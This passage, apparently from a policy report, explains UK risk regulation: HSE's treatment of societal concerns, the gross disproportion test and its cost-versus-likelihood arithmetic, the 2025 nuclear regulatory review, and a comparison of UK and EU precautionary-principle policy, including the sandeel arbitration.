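HSE soon commissioned research on what "societal concerns" meant. The summary of HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* calls it a "nebulous term" that means different things to different people. Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen, who wrote that report, concluded four years later in *Societal concerns and risk decisions* (2006) that the concerns have very different causes, do not always start with the public, and vary in legitimacy. They advised "deep caution" about building them into decisions, especially where the effects on policy would be large.

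Another commissioned report, HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk*, said that society consists of diverse groups whose concerns often conflict. A regulator that says it is responding to society's concerns may have chosen one group's concerns over another's. After Lyme Bay, HSE took the consultation as confirming that the public wanted new controls, but people who answer a consultation are not necessarily typical of the public.

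The House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs took up the wider problem in *Government policy on the management of risk* (2006). The committee thought that ill-defined terms could make people too cautious, and wanted the government to define ALARP, gross disproportion and the precautionary principle more clearly or replace them. The term "societal concerns" is open to the same complaint, because HSE's definition depends on how people would react to an event that has not happened. Two officials could disagree about whether a concern exists and have no obvious way to settle the matter.

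Vague terms also make double counting more likely, as with genetically modified organisms. Because scientists are uncertain about the effects, HSE makes cautious assumptions and concentrates on the consequences. The same uncertainty makes it hard for the public to judge the threat, which HSE counts as a source of societal concern and another reason to give weight to the consequences. That concern may also lead to a stricter type of regulation. Each step might be reasonable, but an official who takes them separately could respond to the same uncertainty three times. R2P2 has no rule to prevent this. Recording which feature of the hazard justified each extra precaution would be a partial remedy.

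The most serious objection is that policy could follow public alarm. R2P2 describes a theory, the social amplification of risk, which tries to explain why people sometimes react strongly to minor risks and ignore major ones. After an airline crash, for example, heavy news coverage, arguments between experts and emotive images can make flying seem much more dangerous. If regulators respond to the reaction, they may spend money on a small risk when that money would have saved more lives elsewhere. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, Wolff (2006) describes how supporters of cost-benefit analysis often call current practices irrational because the same resources could reduce risk further, while some critics want to abandon such analysis because it cannot capture things like societal concern.

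HSE wrote that regulators often come under pressure to act quickly after disturbing images appear, and that "regulating slavishly on such occasions is not the answer". When public perceptions and technical analysis diverge, it may publish a discussion document and look for an option that both sides can accept. It may also decline to deal with part of a dispute. For example, if people use safety arguments to oppose an airport because they fear for the value of their homes, HSE may advise the Commission to leave that question to elected politicians. These practices slow regulation, which at least gives a brief panic time to pass. The demand for licensing after the Lyme Bay deaths lasted through the three years before the licensing regulations were made.

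Some societal concerns are objections to unfairness, not errors about probability. Someone who lives below a dam may accept the engineers' estimate of how likely it is to fail and still object to bearing the risk while others get the electricity. Better information would not answer that objection. HSE argued in its 1992 paper that decisions that redistribute large benefits and costs belong to public discussion, representative institutions and the law. By contrast, a concern based on a mistaken belief about how a hazard works gives the regulator a reason to explain the facts, but only a weak reason to impose new controls. HSE does not systematically distinguish between these two kinds of concern, and doing so would answer much of Ball and Boehmer-Christiansen's criticism about legitimacy.

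### What duty holders have to consider

Under R2P2, a company has to deal with societal concerns only by taking the measures that HSE and the Commission have set out in regulations and the accompanying guidance. It does not have to work out for itself how the public would react to an accident. An activity centre, for example, had to obtain a licence, but it did not have to judge how much extra safety the nation wanted after Lyme Bay.

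HSE treats societal risk a little differently from other societal concerns. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major hazards, says that both individual risk and societal risk should count in the gross disproportion test. Wider societal concern may also count, but only in well-defined circumstances. A chemical company therefore has to consider that one explosion could kill many of its neighbours, but it can usually leave the political consequences to the regulator. HSE (2025) illustrates societal concern with the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which led to a public inquiry.

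*Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) similarly says that train companies and their regulator have different roles and responsibilities, which affects how each should respond to societal concerns. It also prefers the term "collective risk", because a train accident would not be expected to injure many people in the surrounding area.

This division of labour is fair to companies, which can plan for a written rule much more easily than for a change in public mood. It also keeps decisions about fairness with bodies that answer to Parliament. But it depends on the regulator acting in time. Until HSE has written rules or guidance for a new hazard, the company that creates it must still protect individuals so far as is reasonably practicable, but nobody has told it what to do about the wider concerns.

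## Comparing cost with risk when the likelihood is unknown

The gross disproportion test compares the cost of a safety measure with the risk it would remove, and that risk depends partly on how likely the harm is. For a hazard that meets HSE's test for precaution, nobody knows the likelihood, so the comparison has to use an assumed figure or do without one.

### The Edwards computation

*Edwards v National Coal Board* concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make roadways secure, but excused an owner who could show that doing so was not reasonably practicable. The Board stressed how hard it would be to support every roadway in its mines. It did not show what securing this one would have cost, or how that cost compared with the danger, and the Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow.

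Lord Justice Asquith described the comparison as a computation. The owner may omit the measure only if the "quantum of risk" is insignificant beside the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have. Asquith also said that the owner must make the computation before any accident. A court therefore considers how likely the accident seemed beforehand, rather than treating it as certain because it happened.

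The Board had to prove its own defence, and section 40 of the 1974 Act applies the same rule to criminal prosecutions. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a real risk. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Davies* (2002) the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the right to a fair trial, partly because employers are usually best placed to know what they could have done.

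This division matters a lot when nobody knows how likely an accident is. The prosecution has to prove that there is a real risk, so doubt about whether one exists helps the employer. Once the prosecution has proved it, the employer has to show that the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which is hard to show when the size of the risk is unknown. Whether someone should have to prove a new activity safe before starting it is a separate question.

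### The value of preventing a death

To put risk and cost in the same units, HSE needs a monetary value for each death a measure would prevent. In R2P2, HSE used about £1 million, the figure the transport department applied to new road schemes. This figure reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the value of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

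As a working convention, HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer, because it thought people would pay more to avoid them.

The figure has risen with prices and incomes. HSE was using about £1.65 million in 2008, according to its withdrawn circular on major chemical sites. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) gives an indirect guide to the present figure. It criticises a £100 million tunnel to shield about 300 bats from the HS2 railway, which it says cost more than £300,000 a bat, or one sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life. That makes the Treasury's value roughly £1.8 million to £2 million.

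### Disproportion factors

HSE's guidance to inspectors of major hazards expresses gross disproportion as a ratio. The inspector divides the total cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then divides the result by the value of preventing a death. For example, if that value is £1 million, a £3 million device that would prevent one death has a ratio of 3. The cost is net of any savings to the company, such as lower spending on replacement plant.

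How high the factor must be to excuse the company depends on how large the risk already is, in line with Tucker's remark. HSE gives its inspectors these starting points:

| Level of risk | Factor needed to refuse a measure |
|---|---|
| Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| In the middle of the tolerable region | A matter of professional judgement |
| At the boundary of the unacceptable region | At least 10 |

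The device with a factor of 3 would probably be required near the top of the tolerable region, but perhaps not near the bottom. The comparison no longer applies in the unacceptable region.

Neither the Act nor *Edwards* gives these numbers. The withdrawn circular on chemical sites reasoned that a factor below 1 would mean a bias against safety. For the upper value, it said only that 10 "has been suggested", and that it was unclear how the factor should rise between the two. HSE also warns that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. That error is as large as the whole range of disproportion factors, and it arises even at plants that engineers understand well.

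### The break-even likelihood

For a measure that would remove the whole risk, the test takes a simple form. The measure is required unless

C > D × p × N × V

where C is its yearly cost, D the disproportion factor, p the probability of the accident in a year, N the number of deaths and V the value of preventing one. If the measure would remove only part of the risk, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion. Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even probability, p = C ÷ (D × N × V). Above it, the company has to adopt the measure.

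Suppose a measure costs £20 million a year and would prevent an accident that would kill 50 people. If V is £1 million and D is 10, the break-even probability is 20 ÷ 500, or 0.04 a year, which is one accident every 25 years. If D is 1 instead, the break-even probability is 0.4 a year. If the deaths would be from cancer, V is £2 million, and with D at 10 the break-even probability is 0.02 a year.

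The table keeps D at 10 and V at £1 million and shows the most the test could require the company to spend each year.

| Deaths | Probability in a year | Highest yearly cost required |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | £100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 25 | £20 million |
| 50 | 1 (assumed) | £500 million |
| 1 million | 2 in a million | £20 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | £10 billion |
| 1 million | 1 (assumed) | £10 trillion |

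The first row is HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site. At that frequency, the test would require very little spending, even with a factor of 10. The company could refuse the £20 million measure because of its cost until the accident was 200 times more frequent than the limit. HSE would call the risk intolerable long before that, and the company could then no longer rely on the comparison. So when analysts can estimate the likelihood of a large accident, the tolerability limit may protect people more than the cost comparison does.

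The position reverses when nobody can estimate the likelihood and HSE assumes the event will happen. With p at 1, the company would have to accept any cost up to £500 million a year to save 50 people. For a scenario with a million deaths, the limit would be about three times the United Kingdom's annual economic output. The test would also treat hazards with true probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in a billion the same, so a regulator could not use it to decide which to control first.

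Even the phrase "the event will happen" is ambiguous here, in a way that might go unnoticed. It could mean that the accident happens every year, or once in the life of the plant. For a plant that runs for 40 years, the second reading gives a probability of 1 in 40 a year. The test would then require spending at most £12.5 million a year to save 50 people, a fortieth of the amount under the first reading, and the £20 million measure would be optional.

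Depending on the likelihood assumed, the test can therefore require almost any level of spending. Assuming a likelihood is useful for choosing controls but is a poor way to decide how much to spend on them.

HSE's guidance on major hazards suggests a better use of the arithmetic. Under its version of the second condition for precaution, the science must be too uncertain for anyone to rule out a measure confidently by comparing costs and benefits. An analyst can check this without choosing a single value for p. Suppose engineers can say only that the probability of the 50-death accident is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. The break-even value of 1 in 25 is inside that range, so the company cannot rule out the measure on this basis. If the engineers could narrow the range to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, even the highest probability would be 40 times lower than the break-even value, and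 the company could refuse the measure with some confidence.

This works less well for extreme harms. If an accident could kill a million people, the company would have to show that its probability is below 2 in a million a year. If the only evidence were a clean record, it would take about 1.5 million accident-free years of operation to be 95% confident of that. No new technology has such a record, so the comparison would almost never rule out a £20 million measure. The question then becomes whether an accident that kills a million people is credible.

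### What limits the demand

R2P2 has no formula to stop an official from combining a worst-case scenario with a factor of 10, but HSE relies on several other restraints. R2P2's appendix on comparing options says that HSE's own decisions lean towards safety, as the gross disproportion test does for companies. HSE must argue for the extent of this bias in light of all the circumstances, including how much precaution they call for. Officials are therefore not obliged to combine the worst case with the factor of 10, and must defend the combination if they do. However, R2P2 sets no ceiling, so an official with a persuasive argument could still justify a very large sum.

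Where uncertainty is large, or the worst case could kill many people, HSE's guidance for major hazards says companies should adopt measures that are reasonable on the face of it. An engineer can often judge this from a measure's cost and effectiveness. For example, a second valve on a toxic gas line might easily be judged reasonable, but moving the whole plant might not.

HSE also requires action to be proportionate to the risk. This helps little with the first precaution, because nobody can match the size of an action to a risk of unknown size. It helps more with later ones, because, as HSE points out, the risk remaining after a company adds controls may become so low that further measures are likely to be grossly disproportionate. If the first control prevents nine accidents in ten, the most that the proportionality test can require for the next one falls by 90%, whatever the original probability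 was.

A safety measure can also create new risks, which the company has to subtract from the benefit. HSE gives the example of a site that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of one large tank. The neighbours are safer, but the workers who change the drums face more danger. The company has to count that danger as far as it can control it. The assessor has to estimate the risks of both options with the same degree of caution. If an assessor assumes that the tank will certainly burst but uses realistic accident rates for the drums, the drums will look better than they are.

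Good practice limits the demand differently, by giving the company a standard to meet without any estimate of likelihood. It can also allow for a plant's age, since a measure that is standard on new plants may not be reasonably practicable on an old one, where fitting it could cost far more. But a company cannot choose a much cheaper option that protects people less well if the better one is reasonably practicable. There may be no good practice for a new hazard, so this limit is weakest where the likelihood is hardest to estimate.

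### Bans

A ban means that the company, at least, does not have to compare cost with risk. R2P2 treats bans as exceptional, and the examples are narrow. One is the ban on 2-naphthylamine, a carcinogen that HSE thought no control measure could reliably contain. Another bars workers under 18, who are the most vulnerable to lead, from certain jobs in smelting it and in making lead-acid batteries. Adults can still work with lead under strict controls, so the industry continues.

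Neither ban depended on an assumed likelihood. Doctors had known for decades that 2-naphthylamine caused bladder cancer in workers and that lead was poisonous. These cases support banning work when the harm is well established and ordinary controls cannot protect the people exposed. They give much less support to banning an activity on the assumption that a conjectured disaster will happen.

### The 2025 nuclear review

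The British nuclear industry offers evidence of what happens when caution has no clear stopping point. In February 2025 the Government announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without reducing safety. Its final report that November made 47 recommendations.

Fingleton found that regulators and companies had come to focus on "as low as" in ALARP and neglect "reasonably practicable". In his view, the principle sometimes led to demands for ever lower risks even when the benefit was negligible. Good practice contributed to this because the safety features of the latest plant tended to become the expectation for the next one, with no clear link to any increase in risk. This use of good practice would be hard to reconcile with R2P2's narrow definition of the term.

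One of his main examples is a radiation target for people living near nuclear sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which grew out of HSE's nuclear inspectorate, started from R2P2's broadly acceptable risk of death of 1 in a million a year. It then assumed that the risk of fatal cancer is proportional to the dose, however small, at 5% per sievert. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

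The 5% figure is very uncertain at such low doses, so the target depends on an assumed likelihood. International experts still regard the assumption as the best tool available, and Fingleton did not recommend abandoning it. He objected to combining it with an already strict limit on risk. Defenders of the target reply that inspectors only use it to decide when to stop asking for more. But ONR also describes it as reflecting modern standards, and Fingleton found that people treat it as a requirement.

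He also described a reactor whose developers added expensive air filters to the design while regulators were assessing it. The filters reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the reduction lowers a person's annual risk of fatal cancer by about 5 in a billion. Even with a disproportion factor of 10 and a value of £2 million for each death prevented, the gross disproportion test would justify spending only 10 pence a year for each person who received the full reduction. If anyone had applied the test, the developers would almost certainly not have had to add the filters.

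Fingleton found that the nuclear industry rarely calculates costs and benefits, and mostly defends its decisions with qualitative arguments. Companies often found it easier to add a control than to argue with the regulator, but arguing could save them a great deal. The Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by insisting on earthquake protection proportionate to the risk.

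ONR has accepted part of the criticism, saying it knew of cases in which industry or regulators had interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* suggests that people in the industry push ALARP to its limit because they think the consequences of a nuclear failure would be so severe. A large N in the formula has the same effect.

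### Should gross disproportion go?

Fingleton wanted the Government to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and to direct ONR to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as already ALARP unless there were compelling reasons not to. He also proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. One factor in the new test would be whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity.

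He argued that the case law was inconsistent. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered the gross disproportion test in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a case about hearing loss among knitwear workers. Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which he thought required the employer only to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) pointed out that changing the test would have important effects well beyond the nuclear industry.

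Judging by the filters, a new legal test may be less important than using the existing one. Using a factor of 1 instead of 10 would remove the present bias towards safety and cut the justified spending from 10 pence a person to 1 penny, but the filters would fail the test either way. The change would matter more for measures that cost between one and ten times their benefit, particularly at sites where the risk is close to the limit.

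The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted the review's direction. Ministers promised an expert panel on tolerability, and legislation to define "grossly disproportionate" for employers in the nuclear industry. They also promised that the change would not reduce protection for workers or the public. A lower disproportion factor would be hard to reconcile with that promise, because it would excuse companies from some measures they must now adopt. The panel would not reconsider HSE's framework for other industries, the legal dose limits or the assumption about low doses.

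A definition could easily go wrong. The Government's own summary says that companies must take measures provided that the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost. Read literally, this reverses *Edwards* and would excuse a company from a measure because its benefit far outweighed its cost.

Progress has been slow. The panel was due to report by June 2026, but at the end of September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that the new definitions of risk were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). It counted significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. ONR has meanwhile published a policy stating that good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement. Over the summer, it also consulted on revised principles for assessing nuclear safety. *Nuclear industry and public invited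 to shape new safety rules* (Nuclear Industry Association, 2026) gave December as the expected date for the final version.

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone question the evidence behind the reforms. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), they argue that the Government has relied on assumption, played down safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Fingleton did take the Government's commitment to nuclear power as given. He also left out detailed references for his case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the examples are typical.

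Another objection concerns who should weigh wider benefits. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) asks how far the changes might reduce regulatory independence. The Government plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its work. R2P2 leaves these benefits to ministers, and Fingleton agreed that the Government should weigh them when it sets the level of tolerable risk. If ONR also weighed them in individual cases, the same benefit could count twice in favour of accepting a risk.

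## UK guidance and the European Commission's communication compared

The United Kingdom developed its rules on precaution while it belonged to the European Union (EU), which had its own policy. The EU's executive, the European Commission, described that policy in *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), nearly two years before HSE issued the final text of R2P2. In 2002 ILGRA described its own paper as "broadly consistent" with the communication but more detailed.

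### The communication and the trade rules behind it

The Commission adopted the communication on 2 February 2000. The Council of member states' ministers had asked for clear guidelines in April 1999. CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted* (2000) reported that the release coincided with discussions of a White Paper on food safety and a new international agreement on biosafety.

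The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism". World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety and on animal and plant health require a scientific basis for trade restrictions. If the evidence is insufficient, a country may adopt a provisional measure based on the available information, provided it seeks more information and reviews the measure.

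The United States and Canada had used these rules to challenge the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef. The WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that countries may choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide, and that a risk assessment need not be quantitative. The Commission relied on both points. But the EU lost the case because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. Majone thought that the Commission's campaign to establish precaution as a general principle of international law would probably fail or have unwanted results.

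The Commission had more success in the European Court of Justice, which in May 1998 upheld its 1996 ban on exports of British beef against a challenge by the British Government. The court held that EU institutions need not wait until the "reality and seriousness" of a risk to health become fully apparent. The Phillips Inquiry into BSE in Britain reached much the same conclusion two years later.

### The Nice resolution

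In December 2000 the Council passed a resolution endorsing the broad lines of the communication, and EU leaders attached the resolution to the conclusions of their summit in Nice. ILGRA wrote that the leaders had broadly endorsed the communication, but the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000) show that they only "noted" the resolution. The distinction made little practical difference, since neither the communication nor the resolution was legally binding.

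The resolution was more specific than the communication in some places. The Council wanted the people who assess a risk to be "functionally separate" from those who decide what to do about it, but to keep talking to them. It wanted assessments to report minority scientific opinions. If several measures would protect people equally well, it wanted governments to choose the one that restricts trade least. The full text, which the news agency Agence Europe published, repeats the warning about disguised trade restrictions.

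### ILGRA's remit

ILGRA began work before the Commission published its communication. In December 1998 ministers endorsed its remit to develop a consistent policy on precaution, and a White Paper on sustainable development repeated the commitment in May 1999. Consistency was a problem because the UK had signed international agreements that defined the precautionary principle differently. ILGRA wanted its paper to guide British negotiators on future agreements as well as UK departments.

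ILGRA attached a one-page summary of the Nice resolution to its paper. The summary leaves out three of the points on which ILGRA's own policy differs most from the EU's: the separation of assessors from decision-makers, the priority of public health over cost, and the rule on who must supply evidence. ILGRA may have left them out only to save space, but a British official who relied on the summary would have thought the two policies closer than they were.

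| | Commission and Council (2000) | ILGRA (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible harmful effect, and a risk that scientists cannot determine with enough certainty | Good reason to expect harm, and too much uncertainty to inform the decision |
| Level of protection | A political choice, against which officials judge each measure | The same, but with more emphasis on the ordinary principles of good regulation |
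| Assessment and management | Functionally separate | No requirement to separate them |
| Costs | Officials examine them, but public health has priority | Officials examine them, with no stated priority for health |
| Burden of proof | Authorities decide case by case whether to shift it | Presumed to shift towards the hazard creator, to an extent set regime by regime |

### Trigger and scenarios

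ILGRA and the Commission set similar triggers for precaution. ILGRA accepts an analogy or a sound theory as a reason to expect harm. The Commission says that officials should not use a lack of proof of cause and effect, or of a probability estimate, to justify inaction, and that they should take account of a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible. Such a view will often be a theory that could survive peer review, so most hazards would meet both triggers or neither.

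The Commission adds that the possible effects must threaten the EU's chosen level of protection. A trivial effect would therefore fail the Commission's test, whereas under ILGRA's policy it might pass but justify very little action.

Before acting, the Commission wants officials to attempt all four steps of an ordinary risk assessment: identifying the hazard, describing its effects, estimating people's exposure and combining these into an estimate of risk. Where data are missing, it says a prudent approach could be to adopt the worst-case hypothesis. It admits that combining several such hypotheses will exaggerate the real risk, but values the assurance that the risk will not be underestimated. ILGRA's approach is better on this point because it also includes the most likely scenario. The Commission's news service, Science for Environment Policy, seems to have found ILGRA's approach useful,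 since its *Precautionary principle* (2019) includes an adapted version of ILGRA's scenario diagram.

### How much protection, and who decides

The Commission treats the acceptable level of risk as a political choice. A measure is proportionate if it achieves the chosen level without going further than necessary. ILGRA also refers to a required level of protection, and quotes the Council's view that public authorities should set it through a political appraisal. Under HSE's ALARP rule, however, a company that has reached a tolerable level of risk must still ask whether it can reasonably do more.

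Suppose a government decides that nobody should face an annual risk of death above 1 in 100,000 from a contaminant. A company could fit a cheap filter that reduces the risk to exactly that level, or an expensive one that reduces it to half that level. Under the Commission's approach, the cheap filter is enough. Under ALARP, the company would have to fit the expensive one unless the extra cost was grossly disproportionate. If a million people were exposed, the expensive filter would prevent five more deaths a year than the cheap one. If each death prevented is valued at £1 million and the disproportion factor is 3, the company would have to spend up to an extra £15 million a year.

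The contrast is only partial, because the Commission also accepts limits "as low as reasonably achievable" for certain toxic contaminants. It treats these limits, along with safety factors, as part of the prudence scientists exercise when assessing a risk. It reserves the precautionary principle for decision-makers to use when scientists cannot complete the assessment. ILGRA similarly distinguishes the principle from other reasons for caution.

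The Council's separation of scientists from decision-makers might have helped during the BSE crisis, when ministers treated a provisional scientific opinion as if it settled what they should do. HSE, by contrast, characterises a risk, chooses the scenario and proposes the control within one organisation, even though choosing a cautious scenario is already part of the policy decision.

However, a separate scientific committee would face the same difficulty, because it would still have to choose safety factors. The Commission accepts that somebody must settle the policy on such choices before an assessment starts. ILGRA instead asks departments to publish their assumptions and their reasons for invoking the principle, which lets outsiders challenge the choice, but only after officials have made it.

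### The weight of costs

The Commission wants officials to compare the overall costs of acting and not acting, over both the short and long term. They should include an economic analysis where possible, and consider whether a measure would work and whether the public would accept it. But following EU case law, the Commission gives protecting health more weight than economic considerations. The Council said that health "must be given priority".

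ILGRA says that costs and benefits should inform a decision without determining it, and that officials should describe in words whatever they cannot express in money. It does not give health general priority. It wants officials to give full weight to economic, social and environmental factors, and does not want precaution to obstruct innovation.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because HSE's disproportion factors also favour health over money. The EU puts no such figures on its priority for health. Taken literally, that priority could justify any expense for any gain in health, but the Commission rules this out by saying that measures must not aim at zero risk.

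### Who has to prove what

"Burden of proof" covers paying for the research, assessing the risk, and making the case that the activity is safe enough, and these tasks can fall to different people. The law also has to provide for what happens in the meantime.

EU law required medicines, pesticides and food additives to be approved before sale. The Commission explains that this requirement treats a product as hazardous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The authorities can approve the product only for tests until they can evaluate the risk to health with enough certainty. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. A precautionary measure can move the burden of proof to the producer, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule.

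ILGRA starts from the opposite presumption, that once a department invokes the principle, the burden moves towards whoever creates the hazard. They should at least supply the information needed for a decision. ILGRA makes an exception for research that would be valuable to society but that no company is likely to do. Its examples are research into the harmful effects of climate change and into a broad range of drugs that might treat an important disease.

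How much further the burden moves depends on the regulatory regime. ILGRA compares two regimes that both require the applicant to provide the scientific evidence.

| | Nuclear licensing | Pesticide approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The applicant | The regulator |
| What the regulator does | Challenges the applicant to explain why it cannot reduce the risk further | Demonstrates an acceptable level of safety |
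| Nature of the hazard | People dread radiation, and there is no known safe threshold for mutations that may lead to cancer | Most approved substances have an intake at which no effect is expected |

The nature of the hazard explains much of the difference. A pesticide regulator can screen out chemicals that cause cancer by damaging genes, then use animal tests to set an acceptable intake for the rest. The manufacturer gets a fairly definite answer, but the regulator is responsible for the assessment behind it. A nuclear regulator has no comparable safe dose to find, so it can always ask whether the operator could do more. The operator is well placed to answer because it knows the plant best, but the argument has no obvious end, as Fingleton's review later showed. ONR (2017) still links its risk decisions to R2P2.

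### Weak, moderate and strong precaution

ILGRA also drew up a scale of attitudes to precaution, from weak to strong.

| | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology | Markets and inventors should be free to develop it | The same, unless high societal concern overrides this | No presumption in its favour |
| Grounds for intervention | Positive evidence of risk, and a clearly cost-effective measure | The same, but regulators can shift the burden of proof case by case | The risk creator must show that the activity is safe, and cost-effectiveness counts for little |
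| Bans | Very rare | Possible as a last resort | Likely |
| Trade | Free, subject to objective scientific criteria | Usually free, subject to scientific criteria | No automatic presumption of free trade |
| Individual preferences and societal concerns | No weight | Some weight | Dominant |

ILGRA's own policy belongs in the moderate column. It treats a ban as a last resort, takes account of societal concerns and aims for precaution that supports innovation. It leans towards strong precaution on the burden of proof, because it presumes that the burden shifts, while the moderate column only allows it to shift.

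The Commission's policy is also moderate, but it is closer to weak precaution in some respects and to strong precaution in others. The Commission is concerned about trade and refuses to make producers prove safety in every case, which brings its policy closer to weak precaution. The policy is closer to strong precaution in the priority it gives to health and in the Commission's view that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response.

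The scale is more useful for ruling out the extremes than for comparing two moderate policies. It combines several choices that a government could make separately. For example, a government could require manufacturers to prove that their products are safe and still reject any control that is not cost-effective. Few governments would describe their own policy as either outer column does, so almost any official policy will look moderate by comparison.

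### The challenge to "reasonably practicable"

The Commission later challenged the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in court. The case concerned ordinary workplace safety, not scientific uncertainty, but it tested whether EU law allowed employers to weigh safety against cost.

A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". It lets member states limit employers' responsibility for unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, and for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided. The Commission argued that the British qualification limited responsibility further than this. It also cited the directive's preamble, under which safety should not be subordinate to "purely economic considerations". The trade union research institute ETUI-REHS similarly criticised the qualification as "an economic equation".

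The UK replied that the defence was narrow, because an employer had to prove gross disproportion and could not rely on its own financial difficulties. It added that criminal penalties deter employers more than compensation claims, which they can insure against. It also said that it had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in the EU.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission had accepted that employers need not eliminate all risk, and that some risks might be too small to need any measures. But the Commission had not explained clearly what else the duty required, so it could not show how the British law fell short. The Commission had the burden of proof and could not rely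 on presumptions.

HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) announced that the court had upheld a key element of British law. The judgment was narrower than that suggests, because the judges found that the Commission had not proved its case but did not positively approve the gross disproportion test. In *Being reasonable*, McDonald warned that the matter might not be over, because the court's Advocate General had supported dismissing the case but had reservations about the breadth of the defence.

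Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, thought the ruling settled the defence under the 1974 Act for the time being. The ruling left open what similar phrases meant in British regulations implementing other EU directives. Ireland had avoided the dispute by keeping the words "reasonably practicable" but redefining them to match the exceptions in the directive. The same phrase could therefore give employers a broader excuse in one country than the other.

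### The Environment Act and the sandeel dispute

The UK has kept the precautionary principle since leaving the EU in 2020. The Regulatory Policy Committee still cited ILGRA's paper as the policy guidance that year. The Environment Act 2021 lists five environmental principles: precaution, integration, prevention, rectifying damage at source and making the polluter pay. Ministers need to consider these principles, where relevant, when making policy, according to the UK Government's policy statement under the Act. Like ILGRA, the Government hopes the principles will encourage innovation. The duty to consider them does not dictate what ministers decide, and the Act does not change HSE's test for workplace hazards.

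The first arbitration under the trade agreement between the UK and the EU tested a British precautionary measure against an external standard. On 26 March 2024 the UK closed the English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to fishing for sandeels, small fish that puffins and other seabirds eat. The EU argued that the closures were not based on the best available scientific advice, were disproportionate and discriminatory, and denied its boats the access that the agreement promised.

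Part of the dispute concerned a computer model of the North Sea food web. The EU criticised how the model handled deaths from fishing, how it grouped sandeels and seabirds, and where it placed predators. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) records the UK's reply that the precautionary approach justified the closures in any case.

The three arbitrators issued their decision on 28 April 2025. According to World Fishing's *UK upholds sandeel fishing ban*, they found that the UK had based both closures on the best available scientific advice and had paid enough regard to non-discrimination. They found that it had paid enough regard to proportionality when deciding on the Scottish closure but not the English one, which therefore also breached the EU's right of access.

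Both sides claimed success. The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* called the English failure a procedural error and said the UK had no legal obligation to reopen the waters. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025) reported that the UK promised to comply in good faith and that the Commission expected it to outline its measures within 30 days.

### Do the differences change outcomes?

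The UK guidance and the Commission's communication differ mostly in wording on when to invoke precaution. BSE would probably have met both tests by 1989. Both policies make pesticide manufacturers responsible for providing the evidence before approval.

The burden of proof could matter more for a new industrial process that needs no licence. Under the Commission's policy, the authorities or members of the public might have to show that the process was dangerous. A department following ILGRA would expect the company to provide the evidence. But ILGRA's paper is only guidance, so the company could legally refuse unless legislation required it to cooperate. Whether the law requires advance approval therefore matters more than which policy officials follow.

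The difference most likely to change the result is the point at which a company has done enough. A regulator with a fixed level of protection can stop asking for more once the company reaches that level, whereas ALARP can require the company to reduce the risk further, as in the filter example. The further reduction could cost millions of pounds and save lives.

Measures judged under identical wording can still get different results. The English and Scottish sandeel closures had to meet the same treaty terms. The arbitrators accepted the science behind both but ruled against only the English closure, because of how officials had weighed its costs and benefits.

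## Provisional controls and when to relax them

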